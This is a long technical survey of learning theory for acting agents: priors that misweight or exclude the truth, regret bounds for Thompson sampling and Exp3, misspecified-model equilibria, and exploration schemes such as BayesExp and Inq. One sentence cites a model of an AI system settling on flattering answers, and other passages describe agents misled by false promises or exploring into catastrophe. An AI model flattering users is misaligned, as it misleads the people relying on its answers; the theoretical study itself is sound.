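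The theorem also covers algorithms that use several draws from the posterior, with a limit that grows in proportion to the number of draws. It doesn't cover a Bayes-optimal policy, which can switch abruptly from one action to another when the weights change slightly, but a simple argument gives that policy a better limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one prior by the other changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most Hε. Under the right prior, the policy chosen as best for the wrong prior therefore earns at most 2Hε less in expectation than the best policy. In the example, this limit is 0.2, compared with 20 for Thompson sampling.

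Both limits concern an average over environments, so they are consistent with the bad behaviour of Bayes-optimal agents in the earlier examples. To apply them to a single environment, we have to use a right prior that gives that environment probability 1. The 99-to-1 prior is then at a distance of 0.99 from the right prior, and neither limit rules out a total loss.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested learners that estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In one experiment, six arms fell into two groups of three with strongly correlated payoffs, and each task lasted ten rounds. A learner that estimated both the average payoffs and the correlations earned nearly as much reward as Thompson sampling with the true prior, but it needed about 5,000 tasks of exploration. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

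Another experiment had 20 arms and 16 possible tasks, four of which were much more common than the rest. Four of the arms could quickly reveal the current task but never gave high rewards. Thompson sampling never played them, even with the correct prior, because they weren't the best arm in any task. An algorithm that looked one step ahead did play them, and with the correct prior it collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling. None of these experiments varied the number of rounds, so they don't test the H² rate.

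### From prediction loss to regret

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) directly connects a predictor's log loss to a bandit learner's regret. Its main example is again a news site, which has to find out which of the day's new articles readers like. A model trained on past articles uses each headline to forecast the responses of successive readers. To make a recommendation, the learner uses the model to generate every response not yet observed, then picks the article with the highest average response. If the model's forecasts are correct, this procedure is Thompson sampling.

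The model must forecast whole sequences well, not just the next outcome. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails. The right probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both. But only the second coin is worth exploring, because one toss shows how it will always land, while tossing the fair coin teaches the learner nothing. Log loss over the whole sequence shows whether a model captures this difference.

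Let K be the number of arms, and let L be the model's expected extra log loss per arm, in nats, over a full sequence of T outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most

√(K · ln K / (2T)) + √(K · L / 2).

The proof uses a simulated world that behaves exactly as the model forecasts. The learner has the right prior in that world, so a standard result for Thompson sampling gives the first term. Pinsker's inequality gives the second term by limiting how much the regret can differ between the simulated world and the real one. The bound holds even though the learner chooses which outcomes it sees. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for choices that also depend on the current reader.

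The first term goes to zero as T grows, but the second need not. For a predictor, L is the extra loss over the whole sequence, so a fixed L becomes negligible when averaged over many rounds. In the bandit bound, the same L limits the loss in each round. Cai and colleagues explain that this is because an arm the prior has nearly ruled out produces no data that could correct the prior.

The loss can persist, as an example with two arms shows. The safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, and the two cases are equally likely. However, the learner's prior assigns the good case a weight of only 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000.

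Suppose the risky arm is good. A predictor that sees its outcomes loses at most 13.8 nats more than one that knew the probability from the start, and after about 25 outcomes it assigns even odds to the arm being good. A bandit learner with the same prior tries the risky arm with probability one in a million per round, so its chance of trying the arm at all in 1,000 rounds is about 0.001. It almost certainly plays the safe arm every round and forgoes 0.25 a round, or 250 in total. Half of all risky arms are good, so the average loss across risky arms is about 0.125 a round.

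In the worst-case results, the prior gets worse as the horizon gets longer, so the learner always corrects it too late. With a fixed prior, the loss per round eventually fades. For example, a learner that gives the good arm a weight of one in a million will first try it after about a million rounds on average, but over billions of rounds it would lose little per round. Cai and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile the worst-case results with older theorems in which the average regret of Thompson sampling goes to zero.

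The example is also a poor test of the bound's size, because with two arms the second term comes to about 1.8 per round, and no learner can lose more than 1. It does show that a loss per round can persist as the horizon grows, even though L grows only like the logarithm of T.

The second term of Cai and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas Simchowitz and colleagues' bound grows with the square of that number. The results are compatible because the worst cases, in which the loss does grow with the square, have far more arms than rounds. In those cases the first term of Cai and colleagues' bound alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

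All these results concern priors with badly chosen weights. When the true model may not be among those the learner considers, the behaviour of Thompson sampling remains "poorly understood", according to *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026).

### The price of seeing one outcome at a time

Comparing a predictor's nats with a bandit learner's lost reward isn't quite fair. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) compares two learners that both collect rewards. After each round, one of them sees the reward every action would have given. Its choices don't affect its data, so in this respect it resembles a predictor. Marcus Hutter and Jan Poland showed in 2005 that such a learner can give each action a prior weight p and keep its regret against that action to order √(T · ln(1/p)). If the weight of the best action falls from one in a hundred to one in a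 million, this rate rises by a factor of only about 1.7, whereas the corresponding factor for Thompson sampling was 100.

A bandit learner sees only the reward of the action it takes, and Lattimore proves that, as a result, no algorithm can favour one arm without risking more regret when another is best. With K arms and T rounds, if the regret is at most B whenever the favoured arm is best, then for some other arm the worst-case regret is at least of order TK/B. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, a learner that favours neither can keep its regret to around 100 whichever arm is best, ignoring constant factors. A company that wants a regret of only 10 if its existing strategy is best has to risk around 1,000 if the alternative is best. If the regret for the favoured arm stays below a fixed limit however large T is, the worst-case regret for every other arm grows in proportion to T.

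Liu and Li's rates for Thompson sampling fit this trade-off. If the prior gives one model weight p and the other 1 − p, the regret is of order √(T/p) when the first model is true and √(pT) when the second is. The product of these rates is T for every p, so Thompson sampling does as well as the trade-off allows, up to constant factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate in their setting. Exploration narrows the gap between acting and predicting, but no exploration method can close it in the worst case, because the learner must give up reward to get evidence that a predictor receives whatever it predicts.

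## What happens to an acting learner when the truth is missing from its prior?

A predictor whose prior leaves out the truth still loses at most ln(1/w(ν)) more than any hypothesis ν in its list. The natural counterpart for an agent would be a guarantee that it earns nearly as much as the best of the policies its hypotheses would lead it to follow. One reason Bayes' rule doesn't provide this guarantee is that the agent lacks data about actions it hasn't tried, so it can't tell what another policy would have earned.

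The hypothesis with the best forecasts need not lead to the best actions. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the right arm does so with probability 0.4. Each round also shows a light that is on 90 per cent of the time and has no effect on the rewards. The agent considers two false hypotheses. Hypothesis A is correct about the light but swaps the arms' probabilities. Hypothesis B is correct about the arms but treats the light as a fair coin. On average, A's log loss per round is 0.081 nats higher than the truth's because of its error about the arms, while B's is 0.368 nats higher because of its error about the light. After a hundred rounds the evidence favours A by about 29 nats, so the agent pulls the right arm and gets an average reward of 0.4 a round instead of 0.6. It would make the same mistake even if it saw the rewards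 of both arms in every round, because log loss includes errors about the light as well as the arms, though only errors about the arms affect the agent's reward.

### Scoring actions instead of hypotheses

The Exp3 algorithm avoids both problems in bandits. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about how the rewards are generated, so an adversary may choose them.

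Exp3 has no hypotheses about the world. It keeps a weight for each arm and draws an arm at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. It divides the reward by the probability of choosing that arm, then multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential function of the result. The division corrects for the rounds in which the arm isn't pulled. If Exp3 pulls an arm one time in ten and the arm pays 0.6, the estimate is 6 when the arm is pulled and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The estimates for a rarely pulled arm are therefore noisy but correct on average.

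For k arms and T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, Exp3's expected regret against the best fixed arm is at most

√(7 · T · k · ln k).

With two arms, the limit on total loss is about 312 over 10,000 rounds and 3,115 over a million, so the limit on average loss per round falls from 0.031 to 0.003. In the example with the light, Exp3 would ignore the light and come to choose the left arm more often than the right.

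This is the closest thing an agent has to the predictor's fallback, and it has the same weakness, because the best member of the pool may be poor. If two arms take turns giving a reward of 1 while the other gives 0, the best fixed arm yields only half the reward an agent could get by alternating.

One way to get a better comparison is to use whole policies in place of arms. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that taking the best policy for each model turns any class of models into a class of policies of the same size. The learner can try to do nearly as well as the best policy in that class without assuming that any of the models is true. If the environment restarts after every H rounds, the learner can run each policy many times and keep the one that earned the most reward.

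The trouble is the number of trials. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) states a lower bound for Markov decision processes with A actions and S states. For some classes Π of policies, a learner that wants to come within ε of the best policy needs a number of samples of at least the order of

min(A^H, |Π|, S·A) / ε².

This holds even if the learner can sample the result of any action in any state. With a million policies, and at least that many action sequences and state–action pairs, the bound for ε = 0.1 is on the order of 100 million samples. A predictor with a million equally weighted hypotheses loses at most 13.8 nats more than the best hypothesis. The predictor's extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses because it can use each observation to test all of them at once, whereas a learner that tries one policy may learn nothing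 about the others.

### When the environment reacts

Exp3's guarantee becomes hard to interpret if the rewards depend on what the agent did earlier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain the difficulty in terms of losses between 0 and 1, which the agent tries to keep small. Let X_t be the agent's action in round t, and let f_t be a function that gives the loss in that round, possibly depending on all the actions so far. The usual regret compares the agent's total loss with

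min over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)].

In this comparison, the agent plays y in round t, but the environment reacts as though the agent had played its actual actions in all the earlier rounds. No agent could ever be in that situation. Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which replaces the comparison with

min over y of Σ f_t(y, y, …, y).

This is the loss the agent would have incurred if it had played y from the start. The two measures are the same when each round's loss depends only on that round's action.

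An agent's ordinary regret can be close to zero even when its own actions cause large losses. Suppose one action makes every action in the next round lose 1. An agent that keeps choosing it loses 1 in almost every round, but its ordinary regret is close to zero because any other action would have lost just as much in the same round. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as having only learned to make its competitors look bad.

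No bandit algorithm can keep its policy regret small in every environment that reacts to its actions. The proof uses an action y that the agent chooses in the first round with some probability p above zero. The agent loses nothing in the first round. If it chose y, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while an agent that always played some other action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret grows in proportion to T. With two actions, the agent must choose one of them with probability at least one half, so its policy regret over 10,000 rounds can be about 5,000, even though its ordinary regret is zero. This environment is a trap like the two doors, and such traps also harm an agent with the right prior.

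Arora and colleagues also describe an environment that defeats Exp3 without a trap. It copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would pull it. Exp3 estimates the loss of the arm it pulls by dividing the observed loss by this probability, which always gives 1, so the arm it pulls more often builds up the larger estimated loss. Exp3's probabilities therefore even out, and with two arms it loses ½ per round forever. An agent that always pulled the same arm would do far better, because the copied calculations would record losses only on that arm and lower its probability, which would also lower its loss. Exp3 could switch to this policy at any time and soon benefit, but its estimates never show that one arm is better than the other.

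A guarantee is possible if the environment has a short memory. Suppose that the loss depends only on the present action and the last m actions. The agent can then divide time into blocks, play one action throughout each block, and give Exp3 the average loss of the block as if it were a single round. Within a block, all but the first m losses are the ones the agent would have had if it had always played that action. With the best block length, the policy regret is at most about

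(m + 1) · (7k · ln k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

For two arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, the blocks are 47 rounds long and the limit is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. That is about fourteen times the limit on Exp3's ordinary regret. Divided by T, the limit still goes to zero as T grows, and a one-round memory can describe, for instance, a penalty for switching actions. The short-memory assumption limits how long a mistake can matter, as does the assumption that there are no traps.

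### A policy with a blind spot

These guarantees hold for particular algorithms, but not for every policy that learns a broad class of environments. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied Vanessa Kosoy's theory, gives examples of such policies that don't behave sensibly outside the class.

In the simplest example, action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y always has a loss of 1. In each round the agent also observes a 0 or a 1, which is unrelated to the losses. Its hypotheses are all bandits, so under each one the probability of observing 0 or 1 depends only on the current action. One possible policy is to play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, and to play X forever after the first deviation.

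This policy learns the whole class. If the observations are fair coin flips, the pattern continues each round with probability one half, so the agent plays Y for two rounds on average. For any other bandit, that average is at most about 2.2. With a discount factor of 0.999, the expected regret is therefore at most about 0.002, and goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. But an environment that always alternates between 0 and 1 isn't a bandit, and there the policy plays Y forever and has the highest possible regret.

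The agent may still fail if the pattern contains some noise. Matolcsi extends the set of histories on which the policy behaves badly to include any history of n observations in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n observations repeat the one before. Long histories of this kind are still so improbable in every bandit that the policy loses little there by behaving badly on them.

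An agent with more hypotheses can still fail in environments its prior leaves out. An agent that learns all environments with finitely many states (and no traps) can't fail on the alternating sequence, because a two-state machine produces it. Matolcsi's *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* gives such an agent a different sequence to predict, with a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else. No machine with finitely many states is likely to produce this sequence for long, so a policy can have low regret in every environment of the class and still guess every digit wrong. Every fourth digit is 0, which one would expect any reasonable learner to notice, and even always guessing 1 would be right about 61 per cent of the time.

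The sequence is a problem because it isn't random. A real process could easily produce it, yet all of the agent's hypotheses assign it a probability near zero. Dominance rules out this problem for a mixture's log loss. Low expected regret in each environment of a class gives no such guarantee, because it barely restricts what the policy does after histories that are improbable in all of those environments.

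### False promises

These policies have low regret but are not Bayes-optimal. In the first example, a Bayes-optimal agent that knows its actions don't affect the observations has no reason to play Y, because playing X instead would lower its expected loss whatever it expects to see. Matolcsi notes that this argument works even when the true environment is missing from the prior, provided that some hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a positive probability. Otherwise the agent could see something that all its hypotheses rule out, and Bayes' rule would give it no beliefs to act on.

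The protection disappears if the agent merely suspects that its actions affect its observations. In Matolcsi's second example, the agent still loses 1 for playing Y and nothing for playing X, but now it loses a further 10 in each round in which it sees a 1. The actions don't affect the observations, so the agent should always play X. But its prior gives some weight to environments in which playing Y makes 0s more likely, and losing 1 to avoid losing 10 would be worthwhile.

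The agent experiments for a while and finds no sign that its actions make a difference. Then its observations begin to spell out a message in Morse code, over and over. The message says that the agent's actions have made no difference so far, but that if it plays Y until round 1,000, it will get 1,000 rounds of 0s. The agent obeys, but the reward doesn't come. It then receives a new message with an apology and an offer of 10,000 rounds of 0s if it plays Y until round 10,000. The pattern continues with longer and longer promises.

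Whether a Bayes-optimal agent is fooled by this depends on its prior. Suppose that, for each n, the prior gives a fair amount of weight to the hypothesis that such messages will appear until round 10ⁿ and that obedience will then bring 10ⁿ rounds of 0s. Suppose also that every other hypothesis makes the messages very improbable. Once a message has appeared a few times, the agent gives the promise a probability of at least one half. A broken promise refutes one hypothesis, but the next message raises the probability of another hypothesis that has not yet been refuted.

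Discounting eventually ends the deception. At round t, Matolcsi compares a certain cost of 1 now with an even chance of saving 10 at about round 10t. Obedience looks worthwhile as long as

5 · γ^(9t) > 1,

which holds until about round

t ≈ ln 5 / (9 · (1 − γ)) ≈ 0.18 / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9999 that is around 1,800 rounds, and for γ = 0.999999 it is around 179,000. The estimate is rough because it weighs one round of obedience against one round of reward, but it shows that greater patience doesn't help. Those rounds always carry about 16 per cent of the total discount weight, so the agent's regret stays near 0.16 however close γ comes to 1.

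None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap. Each promise concerns a fixed number of rounds, which becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. The class is learnable, and the Bayes-optimal agent learns it, but the class doesn't include an environment where false promises continue forever.

### The closest hypothesis depends on the actions

Economists have studied the same problem with more ordinary mistakes, such as a firm's wrong beliefs about its customers. By Berk's theorem, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth when the data are independent and come from a fixed source. An agent's actions change the data, so they can also change which hypothesis is closest.

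Nyarko (1991) showed in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* that an agent whose prior excludes the truth may never settle on one action. Jin (2026) explains in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that this happens because the hypotheses that best fit the data from each action make another action optimal. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) work through such an example in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*.

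A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10 per unit. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that average sales are a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, which its prior excludes.

If the monopolist charges 2 for a long time, it comes to believe that a = 40 and b = 3, the only permitted values that exactly match its sales of 34. With these values, a price of 10 would sell 10 units and bring in 100, so the monopolist raises its price. It sells only 2 units and earns 20. Several permitted hypotheses fit that result, including a = 37 and b = 3.5, and under all of them a price of 2 earns more. The monopolist goes back to charging 2, where the data again support a = 40 and b = 3, and a price of 10 again looks better.

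As data from both prices build up, no permitted hypothesis fits all the data, and the closest one depends on how often the monopolist has charged each price. The closest hypothesis makes 10 look better if the monopolist has charged it in fewer than one round in 36, and makes 2 look better if it has charged 10 more often. Apart from the effects of noise, a short-sighted monopolist will therefore keep returning to 10 about once every 36 rounds.

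These proportions are what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- The agent's actions maximise its expected payoff given its belief.
- The belief gives positive weight only to hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, where the divergence for each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the hypotheses the agent believes only have to predict the results of its actions as well as any other hypothesis it considers, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium they have to predict those results correctly. The two notions coincide for a single agent whose prior includes the truth, provided the prior places no further limits on what the agent may believe about untried actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every such problem has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, though the agent may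 have to randomize between actions in it. For short-sighted agents whose payoffs contain small random shocks, they also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria.

In the example, the equilibrium belief is a = 40 and b = 10/3. The monopolist expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, and both forecasts are wrong. It expects to earn 66.7 at either price. Its actual earnings, averaged over both prices, are also 66.7, so it can't tell from that average that anything is wrong. It loses only about 2 per cent compared with always charging 2, but it keeps trying both prices forever and never finds out which is better. Unlike the agent that never pulled the risky arm, it has plenty of evidence, but none of its hypotheses can explain what it sees.

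### Outcomes that last

In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) study which actions an agent, whether patient or short-sighted, can settle on permanently. An action can be a long-run outcome only if it remains a best choice whichever of the closest hypotheses the agent comes to believe. If several of these hypotheses agree about that action and differ only about others, the action need only be best under some belief over them. They call such an action a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium.

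They need the stronger condition because beliefs can keep shifting between hypotheses that fit equally well, as they did for the learner who watched a fair coin and considered only biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Their example is a seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. Under the low range 37.5 per cent would buy, and under the high range 62.5 per cent would, so both ranges are equally far from the truth.

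The best price is 5 if the high range is right and 4 if the low range is. While the seller charges 5, its belief follows a random walk, and eventually a run of poor sales makes the low range look more likely. A short-sighted seller then lowers the price to 4. Three quarters of the customers now buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller soon returns to 5. The price of 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, yet the seller can't settle on it. Nyarko's cycles follow from the same theorem, because his problem has no uniform equilibrium.

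An outcome is robust only if the action is strictly better than every alternative, however the agent divides its belief among the closest hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an agent whose beliefs start close enough to those hypotheses will very probably settle on the action forever if and only if the action meets this condition.

Robust outcomes may be bad. In another of their examples, a firm chooses an output of 1 or 2, and a competitor sees the choice before setting its own output to 1 or 2. The competitor picks the high output with probability 2/3 if the firm picks the low one, and with probability 1/3 if the firm picks the high one. The firm's profit on each unit it produces is 4.5 minus their combined output. High output therefore earns the firm 2.33 a round on average, and low output earns it 1.83. But the firm wrongly believes that the competitor decides without seeing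 its choice.

If the firm keeps its output low, it observes high output from the competitor two thirds of the time and correctly concludes that this rate will continue. But it also assumes that the competitor would behave the same way if the firm raised its own output, in which case the firm would earn only 1.67. So it keeps its output low and forgoes about a fifth of its possible profit. High output also sustains itself. Fudenberg and colleagues show that each outcome has a positive chance of becoming permanent, whatever weights the firm starts with, as long as it excludes no value of the competitor's fixed probability.

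An occasional experiment wouldn't correct the firm's mistake. Because the firm thinks its own output makes no difference, it pools all its observations of the competitor. If it chose high output in one round out of twenty, its estimate would fall only from 0.667 to 0.65. High output looks better only when the estimate is below 0.5, so the firm would have to choose it more than half the time to change its mind. An agent with no model of the environment can do better than one with a false model. Exp3, for example, would compare the profits from each output directly, and its usual guarantee would apply because the competitor responds only to the firm's present choice.

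*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends the idea to decision problems in which actions also change the state of the world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) finds both self-sustaining actions and two-step cycles in a model of an AI system that can give honest or flattering answers. Jin shows that cycles can occur even when the agent's model includes the truth, if several of the model's parameter values fit the data equally well. Such cycles can occur only for a set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero.

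### Contrived priors and ordinary mistakes

Matolcsi's examples refute a proposed theorem that low regret inside a class ensures decent behaviour outside it. They don't show how often a policy chosen by a realistic method would fail. An obvious objection is that nobody would build such an agent, and Matolcsi largely agrees about the blind spots. There is no clear reason for a policy to have one, and he doubts that a real failure would look like a policy that goes wrong only on the square-free numbers.

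The Morse code example depends on a peculiar prior that favours hypotheses in which the messages are true. A prior based on simplicity probably wouldn't favour them, because a program that rewards obedience is about as long as one that rewards disobedience. For pure prediction, the theorem on selected bits shows that false warnings of this kind can't fool Solomonoff's predictor forever.

Matolcsi is still unsure whether the same would hold for an agent. The agent's hypotheses would first have to exclude traps, since it couldn't learn the class otherwise. There is no standard way to restrict Solomonoff's prior to trap-free environments. Even then, a large enough future reward can make an unlikely hypothesis worth acting on. A predictor has no comparable reason to account for a hypothesis to which it assigns low probability.

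The economists' examples are much harder to dismiss as contrived, because a firm could plausibly underestimate how sharply demand falls with price or overlook a competitor's reaction. Changing the prior's weights wouldn't remove either mistake. But both agents have very narrow priors. A prior over all computable environments would include the true demand curve (at least if its parameters are computable) and a competitor that reacts, so these failures wouldn't carry over to an agent that used one. That agent would instead face the older problems of too little exploration and of traps that may or may not exist.

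## Can more exploration, or outside help, repair the damage?

Some badly weighted priors need no repair. As shown earlier, if an agent's prior gives positive weight, however small, to every environment in a learnable class, its Bayes-optimal policies learn the class as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also gives every environment a positive weight, yet it can keep an agent on a useless policy forever. (By the definition in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, this prior is non-dogmatic, because it gives no hypothesis a weight of zero.) The two results don't conflict, because the class of all computable environments contains traps and so isn't learnable.

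A small change to the threat shows how much depends on this. Suppose a safe arm pays 0.6 in every round and a risky arm really pays 0.8. The agent gives a weight of 0.01 to the truth and 0.99 to the hypothesis that pulling the risky arm stops all rewards for 1,000 rounds, after which the agent can return to the safe arm. Trying the risky arm is then worth

0.99 · 0.6 · γ^1000 + 0.01 · 0.8,

which exceeds 0.6 once 1/(1 − γ) is above about 300,000. A sufficiently patient agent therefore tests the threat and finds that it is empty. If the threatened punishment lasts forever, the first term disappears, and trying the risky arm is worth 0.008 at any discount factor.

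Patience thus makes up for bad prior weights only in an environment class without traps, and an agent with a fixed γ may not be patient enough. The theorem gives no guarantee when the prior excludes the true environment.

### Exploring more than the prior recommends

A designer can instead make the agent explore even when exploring has low expected value under its prior. The usual standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality, which has several versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value goes to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap averaged over all rounds so far goes to zero, and asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap goes to zero. The weak version permits infinitely many serious mistakes as long as the fraction of rounds they take up goes to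 zero, and the version in mean permits them as long as their probability goes to zero.

Occasional random actions are not enough to meet any of these standards in all computable environments. Suppose a large reward requires twenty unusual actions in a row. An agent that acts at random in one round out of ten completes the sequence with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰ per attempt. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) adds that some features of an environment may be observable so rarely that random exploration, which has to become less frequent over time, keeps missing them. Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, for a whole effective horizon each time.

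BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed and Leike later revised, does this by seeking information. It calculates how much it expects its posterior would change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if it spent the next effective horizon learning as much as possible. If the expected change is above a threshold, which slowly falls to zero, it carries out that plan. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration becomes rarer.

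BayesExp's exploration overcomes a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, if one departure from the policy π would settle whether the threat of hell is real, the expected information gain from departing is about 0.44 bits, and following π never reduces it. Once the exploration threshold falls below that gain, BayesExp departs from π and tests the threat.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age, as it does under geometric discounting. Under a discount of 1/t², each period of exploration lasts a fixed fraction of the agent's age, and no deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The same discount helps Bayes-optimal agents learn environments where no mistake is permanent, so whether a discount is suitable can depend on the class of environments.

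Thompson sampling also works beyond bandits. In the version that Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter published in 2016, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's best policy for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that this is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, whatever the discounting.

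The intuition is easiest to follow in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it follows that environment's best policy, receives less than predicted, and rules the environment out. An environment that predicts too little reward may not be ruled out this way, because its cautious policy may earn exactly the reward it predicts. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent sometimes draws it too. The agent then earns more than was possible in the pessimistic environment, and rules that environment out as well.

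With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.1, each draw has a probability of 0.091 of coming from the ordinary part of the mixture. On average, the agent follows π for ten horizons before the first such draw, which is 440 steps at γ = 0.9, where the horizon is 44 steps. It then follows the optimal policy for the drawn environment. If that policy departs from π, the agent discovers that the threatened punishment does not follow.

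Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it can keep making checks that lose reward forever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided its effective horizon stays bounded. Inq explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from exploratory expeditions of various lengths. The randomness is essential because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011.

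Optimism is a simpler idea, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its data haven't refuted. If that hypothesis is too favourable, the agent earns less than it expected and drops it. An optimistic agent with the 99-to-1 prior would pull the risky arm at once, because its choice doesn't depend on the prior's weights. Leike and Hutter mention optimism as a possible remedy for bad priors, but Cohen and colleagues note that its guarantee, weak asymptotic optimality, covers only a restricted set of environments.

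Extra exploration can lose a lot of reward even when every mistake is reversible. In one of Leike's examples, the agent knows which arm gives a reward of 1 − δ. It also knows that one of the n other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0, but not which one gives 1. With n = 100 and δ = 0.001, a Bayes-optimal agent can settle for the known arm and lose 0.1 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 50.

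Leike also shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret per round that goes to zero if the environment is recoverable, the horizon grows more slowly than time, and the discounting meets some mild conditions. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves badly for t rounds and then switches to the best policy loses a share of the value that goes to zero as t grows. Recoverability is very demanding under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery.

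These methods all address badly weighted priors. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq require the prior to give the true environment positive weight, and more data may not help an agent whose prior excludes that environment. In the earlier example with the irrelevant light, extra exploration would only have made the agent more certain of its mistake.

### An operator takes the controls

In an online discussion of dogmatic priors, one participant proposed that an AI system should begin with a phase of pure learning. The operator would override the agent's choices and force it to try many different outputs, so that it could discover that they don't lead to hell. The participant argued that if this phase were long enough, all universal priors should lead to the same result.

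Leike discusses a theorem by Hutter that gives this some support. If another policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent that watches the resulting history learns enough to act well on it. The agent's own policy may fail to explore, but the agent can still learn properly from data that another policy gathers.

The agent could explore until its best policy was nearly optimal in the true environment and then stop, but as Leike points out, it doesn't know the true environment, so it can't tell when it has reached that point. A critic in the online discussion gave the example of a prior that puts a large weight on a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No reasonable learning phase would test this, and the agent might act on it afterwards.

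Leike and Hutter's construction also shows that no learning phase of fixed length is safe. Let π copy the operator's actions for the first million rounds, then press the same button forever. A dogmatic prior for this π keeps all its weight on the threat throughout the learning phase, because the operator never departs from π. When the phase ends, the agent starts pressing the button. The participant who proposed the learning phase granted that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long phase. A learning phase can therefore correct moderately bad weights, but somebody still has to choose a reasonable prior.

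### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. After the agent falls into a trap, every policy does equally badly, so the agent is optimal by this standard from then on. In the problem with two doors, an agent that picks the wrong door therefore counts as optimal after the door locks.

Exploration that would show an agent that a threat is false will also expose it to the threat if it is real. Suppose that leaving π leads to hell. A Bayes-optimal agent with the dogmatic prior follows π and avoids hell. A Thompson sampler with the same prior has a probability of 0.091 at each draw of acting on an ordinary hypothesis. If that means leaving π, its chance of avoiding hell for fifty draws is under 1 per cent. Similarly, a Thompson sampler that gave a weight of 5 per cent to the hypothesis that nuclear war was beneficial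 would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one at each draw.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about all asymptotically optimal agents, however they explore. It rests on three assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including environments with traps.
- In the true environment, the value available to the agent doesn't approach the maximum of 1. They call this "No Heaven". It allows the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of an effective horizon, again and again, with ever smaller exceptions.
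- The event in question, such as the agent's destruction, stays within reach. This means that some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would bring about the event with at least some fixed probability.

For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, they prove that, with probability one, any event either happens or eventually goes out of reach. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, either the event happens or the share of time it is within reach tends to zero.

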